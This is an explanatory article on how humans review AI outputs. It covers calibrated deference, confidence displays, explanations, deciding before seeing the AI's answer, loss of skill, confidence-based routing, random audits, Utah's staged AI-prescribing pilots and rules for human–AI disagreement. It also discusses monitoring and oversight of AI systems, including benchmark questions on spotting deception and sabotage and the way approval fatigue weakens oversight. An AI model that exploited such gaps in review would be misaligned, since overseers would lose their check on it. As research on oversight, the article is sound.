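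Making reviewers more suspicious of AI could reduce over-reliance, but it would also make them reject more right answers. Accuracy improves with *calibrated deference*, which means accepting the AI's answers more readily in cases where it is more reliable. For example, an AI might be right on 97.5% of 800 clear scans and 60% of 200 blurred ones, or 90% overall. A reviewer who is right 80% of the time on both kinds can raise accuracy to 94% by accepting the AI's answers on the clear scans and using their own judgment on the blurred ones.

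An overall acceptance rate cannot show whether a reviewer does this. Schemmer and colleagues proposed two separate measures, which require the person to answer before seeing the AI's answer:

- *Relative AI reliance* covers the cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share of them in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
- *Relative self-reliance* covers the cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share of them in which the person kept their own answer.

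The table applies to the earlier example, in which the AI is right 90% of the time, the reviewer is right 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. Out of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, both are right in 720, only the AI in 180, only the reviewer in 80, and neither in 20.

| Reviewer | Correct switches to the AI (of 180) | Correct stands against it (of 80) | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every answer | 180 (100%) | 0 (0%) | 90.0% |
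| Keeps every first answer | 0 (0%) | 80 (100%) | 80.0% |
| Accepts 78% of the time, regardless of the case | 140 (78%) | 18 (22%) | 87.8% |
| Accepts 78% of the time, with some discernment | 162 (90%) | 40 (50%) | 92.2% |

The reviewers in the last two rows each side with the AI in 202 of 260 disagreements, but only one tends to resist when the AI is wrong. That reviewer therefore raises the AI's accuracy, while the other lowers it.

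The two rates also affect accuracy unequally. Here, cases where only the AI is right are more than twice as common as cases where only the reviewer is right, so each percentage point of correct switches affects accuracy more. An intervention that raised correct stands by 20 percentage points and lowered correct switches by 10 would look like a success, but it would save 16 right answers and lose 18.

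### Displayed confidence

The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that displaying the AI's confidence made no reliable difference to how well people and AI did together, even though this seems an obvious way to help people decide when to defer.

A confidence figure is useful only if it tends to be lower when the AI is wrong. Shi and colleagues measured this as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer comes with higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It was 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

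A signal of about that quality misses many errors. For example, suppose an AI with 90% accuracy labels 85% of its right answers and 45% of its wrong ones "high confidence", which corresponds to a value of 0.70. In 1,000 cases, 810 answers carry the label, and 94% of those are right. Of the other 190, 71% are right. A reviewer who is still 80% accurate on those 190 could gain 17 right answers by deciding them without the AI. But 45 of the AI's 100 errors carry the high-confidence label, and a reviewer who relies on the label will accept all of them. Shi and colleagues kept Sonnet's confidence hidden partly because work they review suggests that over-reliance is especially likely when a model is confidently wrong.

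### Explanations, and who gains from them

An explanation can help a reviewer by giving them something to check, but it can also make a wrong answer sound more plausible. The trials have found both effects.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports that 76 dermatologists diagnosed skin lesions more accurately, on average, when an AI's predictions came with explanations. Their average accuracy, giving equal weight to sick and healthy patients, rose from 79.9% with predictions alone to 82.7%. The gain was statistically significant, but while 34 dermatologists improved, 22 stayed the same and 20 got worse.

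A study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 found less benefit for clinicians and a clear danger for non-experts. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, 2026) describes how Orson Xu, Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues tested non-experts and primary care clinicians on images of skin conditions. The non-experts judged whether a mole was cancerous, while the clinicians had the harder task of listing the diseases that might explain an image. Both groups saw an AI's prediction with only a confidence level, with similar images, with a heat map of the regions that influenced it most, or with a written explanation from a language model.

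AI assistance generally made both groups more accurate. The non-experts improved by deferring to the AI, and mainly got better at recognising harmless moles. Ghassemi said that a wrong prediction hurt their performance more than a right one helped it, but that they improved overall because the AI was very good. Language-model explanations produced the most deference and made non-experts more confident in their wrong answers. The vague, generic explanations were the most convincing.

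The clinicians were better at recognising the AI's mistakes. They did best with the prediction alone, and written explanations helped them least. Xu suggests that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and test the AI's explanation against it, while non-experts use the explanation to form an opinion. Consistent with this, participants in Marcoccia and colleagues' study almost stopped saying "I don't know" once an AI had given them wrong advice.

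The participants who deferred most were those who did worst without AI. Their deference was partly good judgment, because someone who is often wrong should usually accept the answers of a system that is usually right. They gained from the AI, but because they deferred so often, they provided little protection against its errors and, as a group, would be poor reviewers.

The groups did different tasks, so expertise alone may not explain the difference between them. The two skin studies also had conflicting results on whether explanations help doctors. The dermatologists were specialists, and the explanations they saw imitated the way dermatologists reason, so these may have been easier to check than a language model's general account. In experiments at Google DeepMind, people relied on an AI more appropriately when they saw the evidence it had found without its verdict, which also suggests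 that explanations help by giving people something to check.

### Feedback on the system's record

Reviewers might learn when to trust a system by seeing how its past answers turned out, but this is difficult. An article in the Russian publication Medical Insider, *Врачи продолжали доверять ошибочным подсказкам искусственного интеллекта вопреки данным о выздоровлении* (Хусаинов, 2026), describes two online experiments by Vinas, Blanco and Matute with a total of 223 doctors.

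The doctors imagined treating a rare disease with an unproven drug. An AI classified each fictional patient as belonging to a group more or less likely to respond. The doctors decided whether to give the drug, then learned whether the patient had recovered. They often kept following wrong classifications even when the outcomes contradicted them. In one experiment, they failed to notice that the drug had no effect.

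One recovery is weak evidence about a drug or a classification, because some patients recover untreated. To learn from the outcomes, a doctor who sees one patient at a time has to compare recovery rates with and without the drug in each group. An organisation that keeps records can make this comparison for its reviewers and tell them where the system fails.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

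If an AI's answer shapes what people notice, they might judge better by committing to their own answer first. Researchers call this and similar methods *cognitive forcing* because they make people think the case through. Earlier experiments by Buçinca and colleagues found that cognitive forcing can reduce over-reliance. Zewe reports a similar result from the *Nature Medicine* study, where people deferred more when they saw an explanation before making their own diagnosis.

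Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested the method on a malfunctioning system. Their randomised trial, published in *npj Digital Medicine* that November, had 48 participants. They are described in the paper as physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were early-career doctors and 11 were experienced doctors.

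Each participant listened to 40 recordings of heart sounds, saw them plotted as graphs, and classified each one as normal or abnormal. Half the recordings were abnormal, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation tests, but they had edited its recommendations so that it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the next ten, and none of the last ten. In the last block they also paired each sound with the graph of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was seriously wrong.

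Half of the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they heard the recording. The others listened first, gave an answer and rated their confidence. They then saw the recommendation and could listen again and change their answer. Their first answers also measured how well they did without the AI.

In the first block, the doctors' final answers were right 81% of the time. Accepting every recommendation would have given 90%, so their review made a system that was working well less accurate. As the AI got worse, the doctors were more accurate than it was but less accurate than they were without it. In the last block, every recommendation was wrong. The doctors answered correctly 58% of the time and accepted the wrong recommendation the other 42%.

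Deciding before seeing the recommendation did not help. In the last block, people who decided first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% of those who saw the recommendation first. The researchers had predicted the opposite. The effect of the method differed significantly across the four blocks (p = 0.037), but chance could account for the 12.5-point gap in the last block. With 24 people in each group and the spread of scores that the paper reports, the gap's standard error is about seven points. The trial is good evidence that deciding first gave no large benefit here, but weak evidence that it did harm.

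The decide-first group's unaided accuracy stayed about the same throughout, so these participants had not become worse at hearing the difference. They often classified a recording correctly, then gave up the right answer when the AI disagreed. Their confidence in their first answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led them to doubt themselves instead of the system. Repeated disagreement could mean that either the doctor or the AI was at fault, but the doctors had a high accuracy figure only for the AI.

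Few participants realised that the system had become less reliable. Afterwards, 12.5% said so without prompting, and only 37.5% said so when the researchers asked directly about changes. The procedure did not reveal the right answers, so participants could judge the AI only by their own hearing.

Real malfunctions are probably subtler than this one, and real doctors know more about their patients. The trial also cannot separate the effect of the wrong recommendations in the last block from the effect of the mismatched graphs. Nearly half of the participants had no professional experience, which might explain why they caught fewer errors than the clinicians in the *Nature Medicine* study. But the results were the same after the researchers accounted for experience and self-rated skill.

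Someone with access to many cases could have found the fault much sooner. A system that is 96% accurate makes four or more errors in ten cases only about once in 2,300 tries, so checking the second block against known diagnoses would have been enough to signal a problem. Without known diagnoses, a hospital could still compare the AI's answers with the doctors' first answers. If doctors working alone are right 75% of the time and their errors are unrelated to the AI's, their answers would differ from the AI's on 30% of cases when the AI is 90% accurate and on 75% when it is always wrong. Schlicker and colleagues recommend that hospitals and developers use monitoring tools, because they are better placed to spot such shifts than a doctor treating patients under time pressure.

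Deciding first is therefore useful even if it doesn't improve the individual decision, because it produces a record of independent judgments. It may also have a drawback that the heart-sound trial was not designed to detect. Participants in judge–advisor experiments usually stay too close to their first estimate. If deciding first makes reviewers more attached to their own answers, they will keep more of their right answers when the AI is wrong but give up fewer of their wrong answers when the AI is right. When the AI is much better than the reviewers, the losses can exceed the gains. The analysts in Anthropic's trial show, however, that people don't always hold so firmly to an opinion they have stated.

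### Loss of skill, and training

The heart-sound trial was short, and people who use AI for years may lose the ability to review its work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on Bainbridge's (1983) *irony of automation*: the more a system does, the less its operators practise and the less they know about the current situation, so they are least prepared when it fails and they have to take over.

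Mitchell and colleagues think AI agents make this worse. An agent gathers the evidence and weighs the options, but people build and keep expertise by doing that work themselves. It also produces more text than anyone can read and asks for permission so often that users stop paying attention to what they approve, which is called *approval fatigue*. Users then rely on shortcuts. In one study the paper cites, experienced software developers assumed that an agent's plan described what it would do, and that code was correct if it passed its tests.

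Lost skill would damage review in two ways. If the reviewer in the table went from being right 80% of the time to 70%, the cases in which only they were right would fall from 80 to 70, so they could correct fewer of the AI's errors. Cases in which only the AI was right would rise from 180 to 270, giving them more chances to override a right answer. The AI would then be right in 79% of their disagreements instead of 69%, so the reviewer would need better judgment about when to override it while their judgment was getting worse.

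The evidence that this happens is suggestive so far. Mitchell and colleagues' position paper relies on a mixture of studies and users' own reports. One study it cites found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but that is far from showing that they became worse at spotting errors. An observational study of several colonoscopy centres by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) is more relevant. Schlicker and colleagues cite it as evidence that doctors may lose skill after working with AI, but an observational study cannot rule out the effects of other changes at the same centres. In the heart-sound trial, the doctors' confidence declined over 40 recordings but their unaided accuracy did not, so a reviewer may start deferring to a system before losing any skill.

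Schlicker and colleagues suggest that requiring doctors to make their own diagnosis first might preserve their skills, though it takes more time. An organisation could ask for this on only a sample of cases. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, teaching them to recognise fatigue and setting up routines that keep their expertise in use. They draw on research into automation and human attention, but do not test these proposals in a trial.

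Evidence on training people to review AI is also limited. Agarwal and colleagues introduced their radiologists to the AI's record beforehand, but its predictions still did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average. The doctors in the heart-sound trial received accuracy figures and a practice recording, and the figures may have made their decisions worse once the figures no longer held. Average accuracy helps reviewers judge how much to trust a system overall, but to know when to defer, they need to know which cases it gets wrong. The *Nature Medicine* study found that the AI did better than people when signs of disease were subtle, and that people did much better when a patient had atypical symptoms or the image contained unrelated features. Training could teach reviewers to recognize these kinds of cases before deciding whether to accept the AI's diagnosis.

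## Choosing which cases a person reviews

If software can sort the cases first, reviewers don't have to work out when to trust an AI. *Routing* means choosing, for each case, whether to use the AI's answer or have a person decide. In the earlier example of clear and blurred scans, a hospital could raise accuracy from 90% to 94% by sending only the blurred ones to the reviewer.

The change in accuracy from routing is

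share of cases sent to people × (people's accuracy on those cases − the AI's accuracy on those cases)

which in this example is 0.2 × (0.80 − 0.60), or four percentage points. It makes no difference how well people would do on the remaining cases, because they never decide them. A reviewer who is worse than the AI overall can therefore still improve its results, provided that someone can identify in advance a group of cases on which the reviewer is better.

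### The routing procedure

Developers usually look for that group with the AI's own confidence:

1. Get a confidence score for each answer. They can ask the model how sure it is, or put the same question to it many times and count how often it gives its most common answer.
2. Use test cases with known answers to check whether the scores are calibrated. If not, a fitted curve can convert each score into the accuracy that answers with that score actually achieve.
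3. Have people answer the same test cases. For each possible threshold, calculate the overall accuracy if the AI decided the cases above it and people decided the rest. Choose the best threshold, then confirm the gain on fresh cases.
4. In use, let the AI's answer stand above the threshold and send the other cases to people.

Machine-learning researchers have studied this problem in two ways. In *selective prediction*, a model declines to answer when it is likely to be wrong. *Learning to defer* also accounts for the person's ability, by training the model to hand over the cases that the person is more likely than the model to get right.

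A similar method can help where a person has to make every decision. *The Value of AI Advice* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2024) introduces an AI adviser that gives advice only when the expected improvement justifies the time an expert would spend resolving a disagreement. In simulations, it added more value than ordinary advisers, which comment on every case.

### The Google DeepMind fact-checking study

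*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested routing on 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot gave users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers had labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers took the majority label as the truth.

The AI in the study was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained for fact-checking. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out relevant quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence, discarded the badly formatted runs and took the most common verdict. The confidence score was the share of the remaining runs that agreed with this verdict.

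In the first wave, 475 online workers checked the same sentences without help from the AI. They gave about five ratings per sentence, which the researchers combined by majority vote.

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone (majority vote) | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| Routing, people unassisted | 89.3% |
| Routing, people shown the AI's evidence | 91.3% |

(The paper's appendix gives 84.7% for people alone, which is still below the AI.)

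The confidence threshold was 0.62, which sent 280 sentences, or 15%, to people. On those sentences the AI was right 60.5% of the time and people 71.3%. The formula above gives a gain of 1.6 points, which matches the observed gain. On the other 1,638 sentences, the main figures imply that the AI was right about 92% of the time and people about 82%, so letting people decide those would have lowered accuracy on them by about 10 points.

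Routing also makes it easier for a reviewer's overrides to improve on the AI's decisions. Across all the sentences, the reviewer's catch rate would have to be more than seven times their false-override rate, but on the 280 low-confidence sentences, 1.5 times is enough.

Jain and colleagues chose the threshold on the same sentences that they used to measure the gain, so they probably overestimated the gain slightly. But routing also beat the AI alone at a range of other thresholds, so the result doesn't depend on that one choice.

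### What to show people on the hard cases

On the 280 low-confidence sentences, the AI was less accurate than the people it was meant to help. To test whether it could still help them, the researchers compared an unassisted group with nine groups that each saw different parts of its output. The table gives the average accuracy of individual workers in three of the ten groups. The figure of about 45% is calculated from the other numbers.

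| What workers saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

Workers who saw the AI's verdict and reasoning did best when the AI was right, but far worse than unassisted workers when it was wrong. Adding the AI's confidence didn't prevent this over-reliance, and workers who saw only a verdict and a confidence score also relied on the AI too much. Offering some workers a bonus equal to their hourly pay for reaching 80% accuracy didn't prevent over-reliance either.

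Only the search results and quotations together raised overall accuracy significantly. They helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong, perhaps because the AI had often found useful sources even when it drew the wrong conclusion from them. Search results alone made little difference. A debate format, which showed the AI's case for "accurate" beside its case for "inaccurate", also made little difference. It contained twice as much text as any other format, and workers may have ignored it.

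The researchers then collected more ratings from people who saw the evidence, and took the majority vote on each sentence. These votes were right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which produced the 91.3% in the first table. But they opened this round to everyone who had taken part before, so some of the improvement over 89.3% may come from practice.

A later wave supports that suspicion. By then, individual workers' unassisted accuracy on all the sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Routing with their majority votes was 90.3% accurate without assistance and barely better, at 90.5%, with the evidence. Showing workers the AI's full output, including its confidence, now reduced their accuracy on the low-confidence sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. An organisation that tests a display on new reviewers should therefore test it again once they have experience.

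In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk on the project, Bridgers (2024) raised the possibility of varying the kind of assistance with the AI's confidence. The team tried this in the last wave, and it was no more accurate than using one kind of assistance throughout.

Rishub Jain, one of the study's two lead authors, left DeepMind in May 2026 and joined a former Google colleague in starting Sampura Research, the non-profit behind the study of AI assistance described earlier. It aims to build better "judges", meaning people, AI models or combinations of the two that assess whether an AI system is behaving correctly and safely, and plans a leaderboard to compare them. The founders accept that AI alone may turn out to be the best judge of AI.

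### Where routing fails

With a confidence threshold, people don't review the errors an AI makes with high confidence. The DeepMind system made about 236 errors, and about 125 of them were on sentences above the threshold, which no person would see. Even if reviewers had judged the other 280 sentences perfectly, accuracy would have risen only to 93.5%.

Confidence was even less useful for choosing which questions people should answer in a follow-up that Jain led. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) divided questions about specialist knowledge, facts, long documents and deception between human raters and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. They set their routing thresholds on 40% of the questions and tested them on the other 952. On those 952, GPT-5-mini alone was right 68.9% of the time, and the human raters' majority answer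 was right 49.9% of the time. The best of several routing rules reached 69.3%, or about four more correct answers than the model alone.

A perfect router would have raised accuracy much more, to about 78%, because the raters were right and the AI was wrong on 8.9% of the questions. But on the deception questions, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Questions that got low-confidence answers were also often hard for people. In a test set of 122 questions with especially low confidence, the AI was right 37.7% of the time and unassisted people only 28.4%, so sending all of those questions to people would have made the results worse.

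Xu and colleagues found differences that a better router might use. People were good at noticing manipulation and the warning signs of everyday fraud, while the AI was better at spotting technical threats and sabotage hidden in routine work. The researchers didn't test a router that used these differences. Their raters were members of the public, and experts might have correctly answered more of the questions that the AI got wrong.

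A threshold can stop working when the kind of case changes. Suppose a hospital buys a new scanner, and the AI reports 90% confidence on its images but is right on only 60% of them. All of these images pass the threshold. The reviewers' workload stays the same, so it doesn't alert the hospital to the problem.

As the AI improves, there are also fewer cases on which people do better. If a new version of the DeepMind system matched the raters on the 280 hard sentences, sending those sentences to people would take time and improve nothing. Small gains are also hard to confirm. Xu and colleagues estimate that their study had a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one they observed, barely above the 5% chance of a false positive when there is no effect. An organisation could therefore keep paying for human decisions long after they stopped helping.

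Routing may also change the reviewers. Someone who saw only the 280 hard sentences would see the AI fail on about 40% of them, and might conclude that it was unreliable in general. Reviewers who never see routine cases may also forget what they look like, but they get more practice on difficult ones. Neither study measured these effects.

### Random audits

In a random audit, a person reviews a sample of cases chosen regardless of the AI's confidence. This is a poor way to correct errors. Auditing 5% of the DeepMind system's confident answers would cover about 82 sentences and catch about six of the 125 errors. But an audit lets overseers estimate how often confident answers are wrong, which they can't learn from routing alone. In the scanner example, an audit would eventually expose the fault, and the audited cases would provide new test data for resetting the threshold.

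However, an audit needs a standard more reliable than the AI. Suppose DeepMind's ordinary raters had audited the confident answers, and their errors were unrelated to the AI's. They would have disagreed with about 23% of the answers, and the AI would have been right in 72% of those disagreements. An organisation that counted every disagreement as an AI error would overestimate the error rate threefold. It would do better to use a trained panel, as the researchers did for their reference labels, or to wait for each case's outcome.

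### Staged loosening in Utah

Regulators can also start with full review and reduce it as a system builds a track record. In October 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the AI can choose only from preapproved treatments, and the pilot excludes severe acne and oral drugs.

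ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) quotes the company's account of three stages of physician review. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before it reaches the patient. In the second stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards. After that, physicians review only a sample, along with every case that involves a side effect or that the system passes to a person. ABC News reports that the sample is 10% of prescriptions each month, while ASCO AI in Oncology describes a weekly sample. To move to the next stage, the company must get the state's written approval and meet safety targets, including 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events.

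The first stage is a reasonable test for common faults. If the true rate of physician agreement were only 90%, the AI would have about a 6% chance of reaching 95 agreements in 100 cases. Rare harm is much harder to rule out. Even if 500 patients had no serious adverse events, the true rate could still be about one in 170. Physicians can also stop a dangerous prescription in the first stage, so a lack of harm among those 100 patients reflects both the AI's prescribing and the physicians' review.

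Sampling later on gives limited protection against rare errors. If ten of 5,000 prescriptions were dangerous, a 10% sample would include one of them on average and none about a third of the time. Reviewing every reported side effect is therefore important, although it starts only after a patient has been harmed.

The agreement target has the same weakness as an audit by ordinary raters, because an AI that shared the physicians' mistakes would pass and one that corrected them would score lower. Agreement is still a sensible first test for a new system, which has not yet been shown to be better than physicians, but it cannot establish that the system is better.

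The Utah Department of Commerce has set stricter targets for an AI that renews psychiatric prescriptions: more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests, which a physician checks in advance, and more than 99% on the next 1,000, which physicians check afterwards. Monthly random samples follow. At every stage, the software must pass certain patients to a clinician, including anyone who shows signs of suicidality or mania. These fixed rules don't depend on the AI's confidence. According to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a summary by the law firm Dinsmore, another renewal pilot requires physicians to check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. Checking each class separately helps prevent a good average from hiding poor results on one kind of medicine.

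The consumer group Public Citizen, citing medical scholarship, objects in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that such designs make human review "episodic rather than continuous". Less review isn't a fault in itself if the AI is more accurate than the physicians. The more serious problem is that the early stages test one version of the software on one group of patients. Nolla's chief medical adviser said in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that he hopes to extend the programme to patients as young as 13. The record from adults would be weak evidence of how well the AI prescribes for teenagers, so physicians would need to start again by checking every prescription.

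## What to do when the reviewer and the system disagree

When a human reviewer and the AI disagree on a case, an organisation needs a rule for deciding the outcome. The choice of rule can change accuracy by 20 percentage points or more, even with the same reviewer and AI.

### What a disagreement reveals

Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time, a reviewer does so 70% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. Out of 1,000 questions, both are right on 630, only the AI on 270, only the reviewer on 70, and neither on 30. They disagree on 340 questions, and the AI is right on 79% of those.

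A disagreement is a useful warning because it raises the chance that the AI is wrong from 10% to 21%. But the AI is still almost four times as likely to be right as the reviewer. Accuracy is 70% if the reviewer's answer always prevails and 90% if the AI's does. This warning also requires a person to review every case, whereas routing by confidence picks out doubtful cases before anyone looks at them.

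A third judge could decide only the disputed cases. The AI is right on 79.4% of these, so the judge has to be right on more than that to improve on it. A judge who was right on 80% would bring overall accuracy to 90.2%, a gain of two right answers from examining 340 cases. A judge who was right on 90% would bring it to 93.6%. With an AI that is right 99% of the time, the judge would have to be right on more than 97.7% of the disputes to improve on it.

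Shared errors make the judge's task harder. In the table, the AI is still right 90% of the time and the reviewer 70%, but they are wrong together more often.

| Both wrong | They disagree | Break-even for the third judge | Accuracy if the judge is right on 80% of disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% of cases (unrelated errors) | 34% | 79% | 90.2% |
| 6% | 28% | 86% | 88.4% |
| 9% | 22% | 95% | 86.6% |

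The judge may also share errors with the AI or the reviewer. Suppose a judge who is right 80% of the time overall is wrong on half the cases that the AI gets wrong. Accuracy after the judge's decisions is then 89%. If the judge is instead wrong on half the cases that the reviewer gets wrong, accuracy is only 83%, because most disputes come from the reviewer's errors. A colleague with the same training as the reviewer may therefore be a poor choice of judge.

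Philosophers have mostly debated disagreement between *epistemic peers*, people with similar abilities and the same evidence. Conciliationists, such as David Christensen, hold that each peer should move towards the other's view, while defenders of steadfastness think a person may sometimes stand firm. The case for moving is stronger when the other party is more reliable. Under Adam Elga's rule, your confidence in your answer should equal the chance you would have given yourself, before seeing the case, of being right in such a disagreement. For the reviewer above, that is 21%. Linda Zagzebski goes further, arguing that an authority's judgment should replace a person's own reasons. Jennifer Lackey objects that people who set their own reasons aside can't notice when an expert is badly wrong.

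### Following the more confident party, or averaging

One rule is to get a probability from both the reviewer and the AI, then follow whichever is more confident. On yes-or-no questions, this always gives the same verdict as averaging the two probabilities. If the AI puts "yes" at 90% and the reviewer puts it at 30%, the average is 60%, so the verdict is the AI's "yes". If the reviewer instead puts it at 5%, the average is 47.5%, so the verdict is the reviewer's "no".

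Both rules reward overconfidence. Suppose the AI correctly reports 90% confidence in every case. The reviewer claims 95% confidence in four cases out of ten but is right in only 80% of those. The reviewer then wins every dispute in those cases, and overall accuracy falls from 90% to 86%. An organisation can use each party's past record to correct their stated confidence, which would solve the problem in this example. But the "no free lunch" theorem shows that either rule can still do worse than both parties, even when both are calibrated.

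For numerical estimates, averaging produces a real compromise, but it still does worse than the AI alone when the reviewer is much less accurate.

### Requiring a reason for an override

Companies often let planners change statistical sales forecasts. A planner may know about a promotion next month that the forecast doesn't account for, or may just feel that the number is wrong. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) found that forecasters at four large companies made too many changes.

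An experiment in *Improving the voluntary integration of statistical forecasts and judgment* (2000) tested three remedies. Forecasts became more accurate when participants had to record a reason for changing the statistical forecast. They also improved when the statistical forecast was the default and participants had to request a change explicitly. Asking for an adjustment instead of a new forecast was less successful.

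Doctors have tried a similar rule for antibiotics, described in the pilot trial *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*. When a clinician orders an antibiotic for an illness that doesn't need one, an alert summarises the guideline and prompts them to write a justification, which other clinicians can see in the patient's record. If they leave it blank, the record shows that they gave no justification. They don't have to justify an order they cancel, and the alert doesn't appear for patients whose chronic conditions exempt them from the guideline.

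The pilot found no significant effect, but a larger randomised trial of 248 clinicians at 47 primary care practices in Boston and Los Angeles found one. Over 18 months, inappropriate prescribing fell from 23.2% to 5.2% of relevant visits under the rule, and from 24.1% to 13.1% in practices with no such measures. The estimated effect of the rule was a drop of about seven percentage points. But the trial measured how often clinicians departed from a guideline, so it can't show whether a similar rule for AI would also discourage correct overrides.

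Reducing good and bad overrides equally can't make the result better than the AI alone. If the reviewer in the first example were free to override at every disagreement, they would make 270 bad overrides and 70 good ones. A rule that stopped 80% of both would leave 54 bad and 14 good, for an accuracy of 86%. A rule that stopped 90% of the bad ones and 30% of the good ones would leave 27 bad and 49 good, and accuracy would rise to 92.2%.

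One way to get this kind of selectivity is to require the reviewer to name a relevant fact that the AI didn't have. But a new fact can still be a bad reason to override, as when the weaker bail judges jailed people for having no telephone number. An organisation should record reviewers' reasons and check which ones lead to correct overrides. It should also allow an override without new evidence when the reviewer can point to a definite mistake in the AI's reasoning.

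A trial described in *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)* uses the method in a setting closer to AI review. A machine-learning model identifies patients at elevated risk of an overdose, and clinicians must justify certain prescriptions for them, such as a high opioid dose or an opioid combined with a benzodiazepine (a sedative). The trial has no results yet.

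### Making the AI's answer pass checks

If only overrides require a written reason, a tired reviewer has an incentive to accept everything. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, propose a procedure in which acceptance has to be justified instead. The reviewer asks the AI for details they can check, such as whether two talks in a conference schedule use the same room. They accept the answer after it passes enough checks, and reject it if it fails one or they run out of time.

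Suppose a false answer has at most a 50% chance of passing each check, even allowing for the reviewer's mistakes. Its chance of passing five checks is at most about 3%, and its chance of passing ten is at most 0.1%. But if a true answer has a 95% chance of passing each check, it passes all five only 77% of the time, and all ten 60% of the time. More checks therefore reject more false answers but also more true ones. The guarantee also requires a known limit on how often false answers pass a check, which is available for schedules and some calculations but not for most medical or legal judgments. Zhang and colleagues tested the method only with AI models as reviewers, and the answers that passed were more accurate than the rest for only some pairs of models.

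### Asking a second reviewer

An organisation could also ask another reviewer to settle the dispute. If this person is right 70% of the time, like the first reviewer, accuracy falls to 86.8%. Even when both reviewers independently reject the AI's answer, the AI is right 62% of the time. An override becomes more likely to help than to harm only when three such reviewers all independently reject the answer. Alternatively, two AI systems could argue for the opposing answers before a judge.

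Breast screening provides a large test of human arbitration because Britain's National Health Service already has two people read each mammogram. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) replaced the second reader with a Google AI system, using past mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres. Pairs of readers arbitrated when the first reader and the AI disagreed, and at one centre they also reviewed cases that both had marked for recall for further tests. The researchers knew which women were diagnosed with cancer in the following 39 months.

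The table compares recalls before and after arbitration. "Before" counts a woman as recalled if either of the two readers wanted to recall her.

| | Human and AI, before | Human and AI, after | Two humans, before | Two humans, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled: cancers originally found at this screening | 99.1% | 92.3% | 100% | 92.6% |
| Recalled: cancers found between screenings | 32.4% | 8.8% | 15.4% | 5.9% |
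| Recalled: cancers found at the next screening | 34.0% | 8.1% | 12.8% | 5.5% |
| Not recalled: women without cancer | 88.2% | 96.8% | 91.3% | 96.5% |

The AI flagged many cancers that human readers had missed, but arbitration removed most of that advantage. The final results with AI were about as good as those with two human readers, and the researchers estimated that using AI would cut reading time by 40%.

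The arbitrators overruled the AI's recall for 2,307 women without cancer and 93 with it, so they were right 96% of the time, much more often than the reviewer in the example. They still did more harm than good if finding one of those cancers earlier is worth more than about 25 unnecessary recalls. That comparison probably makes the AI look better than it was. The location was known for 84 of the cancers, and the AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of them, so a recall might not have found those tumours.

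The arbitrators often had information the AI lacked. Three-quarters of the 93 women had earlier mammograms, which the AI didn't use, and Warren and colleagues suggest that seeing no change may have reassured readers. A rule requiring new evidence would probably have allowed many of these mistaken overrides.

The direction of the disagreement also matters. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes an AI "safety net" in Germany's screening programme that prompts radiologists to reconsider examinations it rates as suspicious. Radiologists saw this alert 2,233 times and accepted it 1,077 times, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Radiologists also made 1,905 recalls after examinations that the AI had rated as normal, which led to 20 diagnoses. So 38% of the recalls prompted by the AI found cancer, compared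 with 1% of those made against its rating. These counts don't show how many cancers radiologists missed by rejecting the alert.

A second reviewer who sees the first answer is less independent. In the British study *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, human readers didn't see the AI's opinion until they had decided. If they chose not to recall a woman the AI had flagged, a panel of senior readers examined the case again, with instructions to recall her even for subtle changes that might be cancer.

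### Waiting for more evidence

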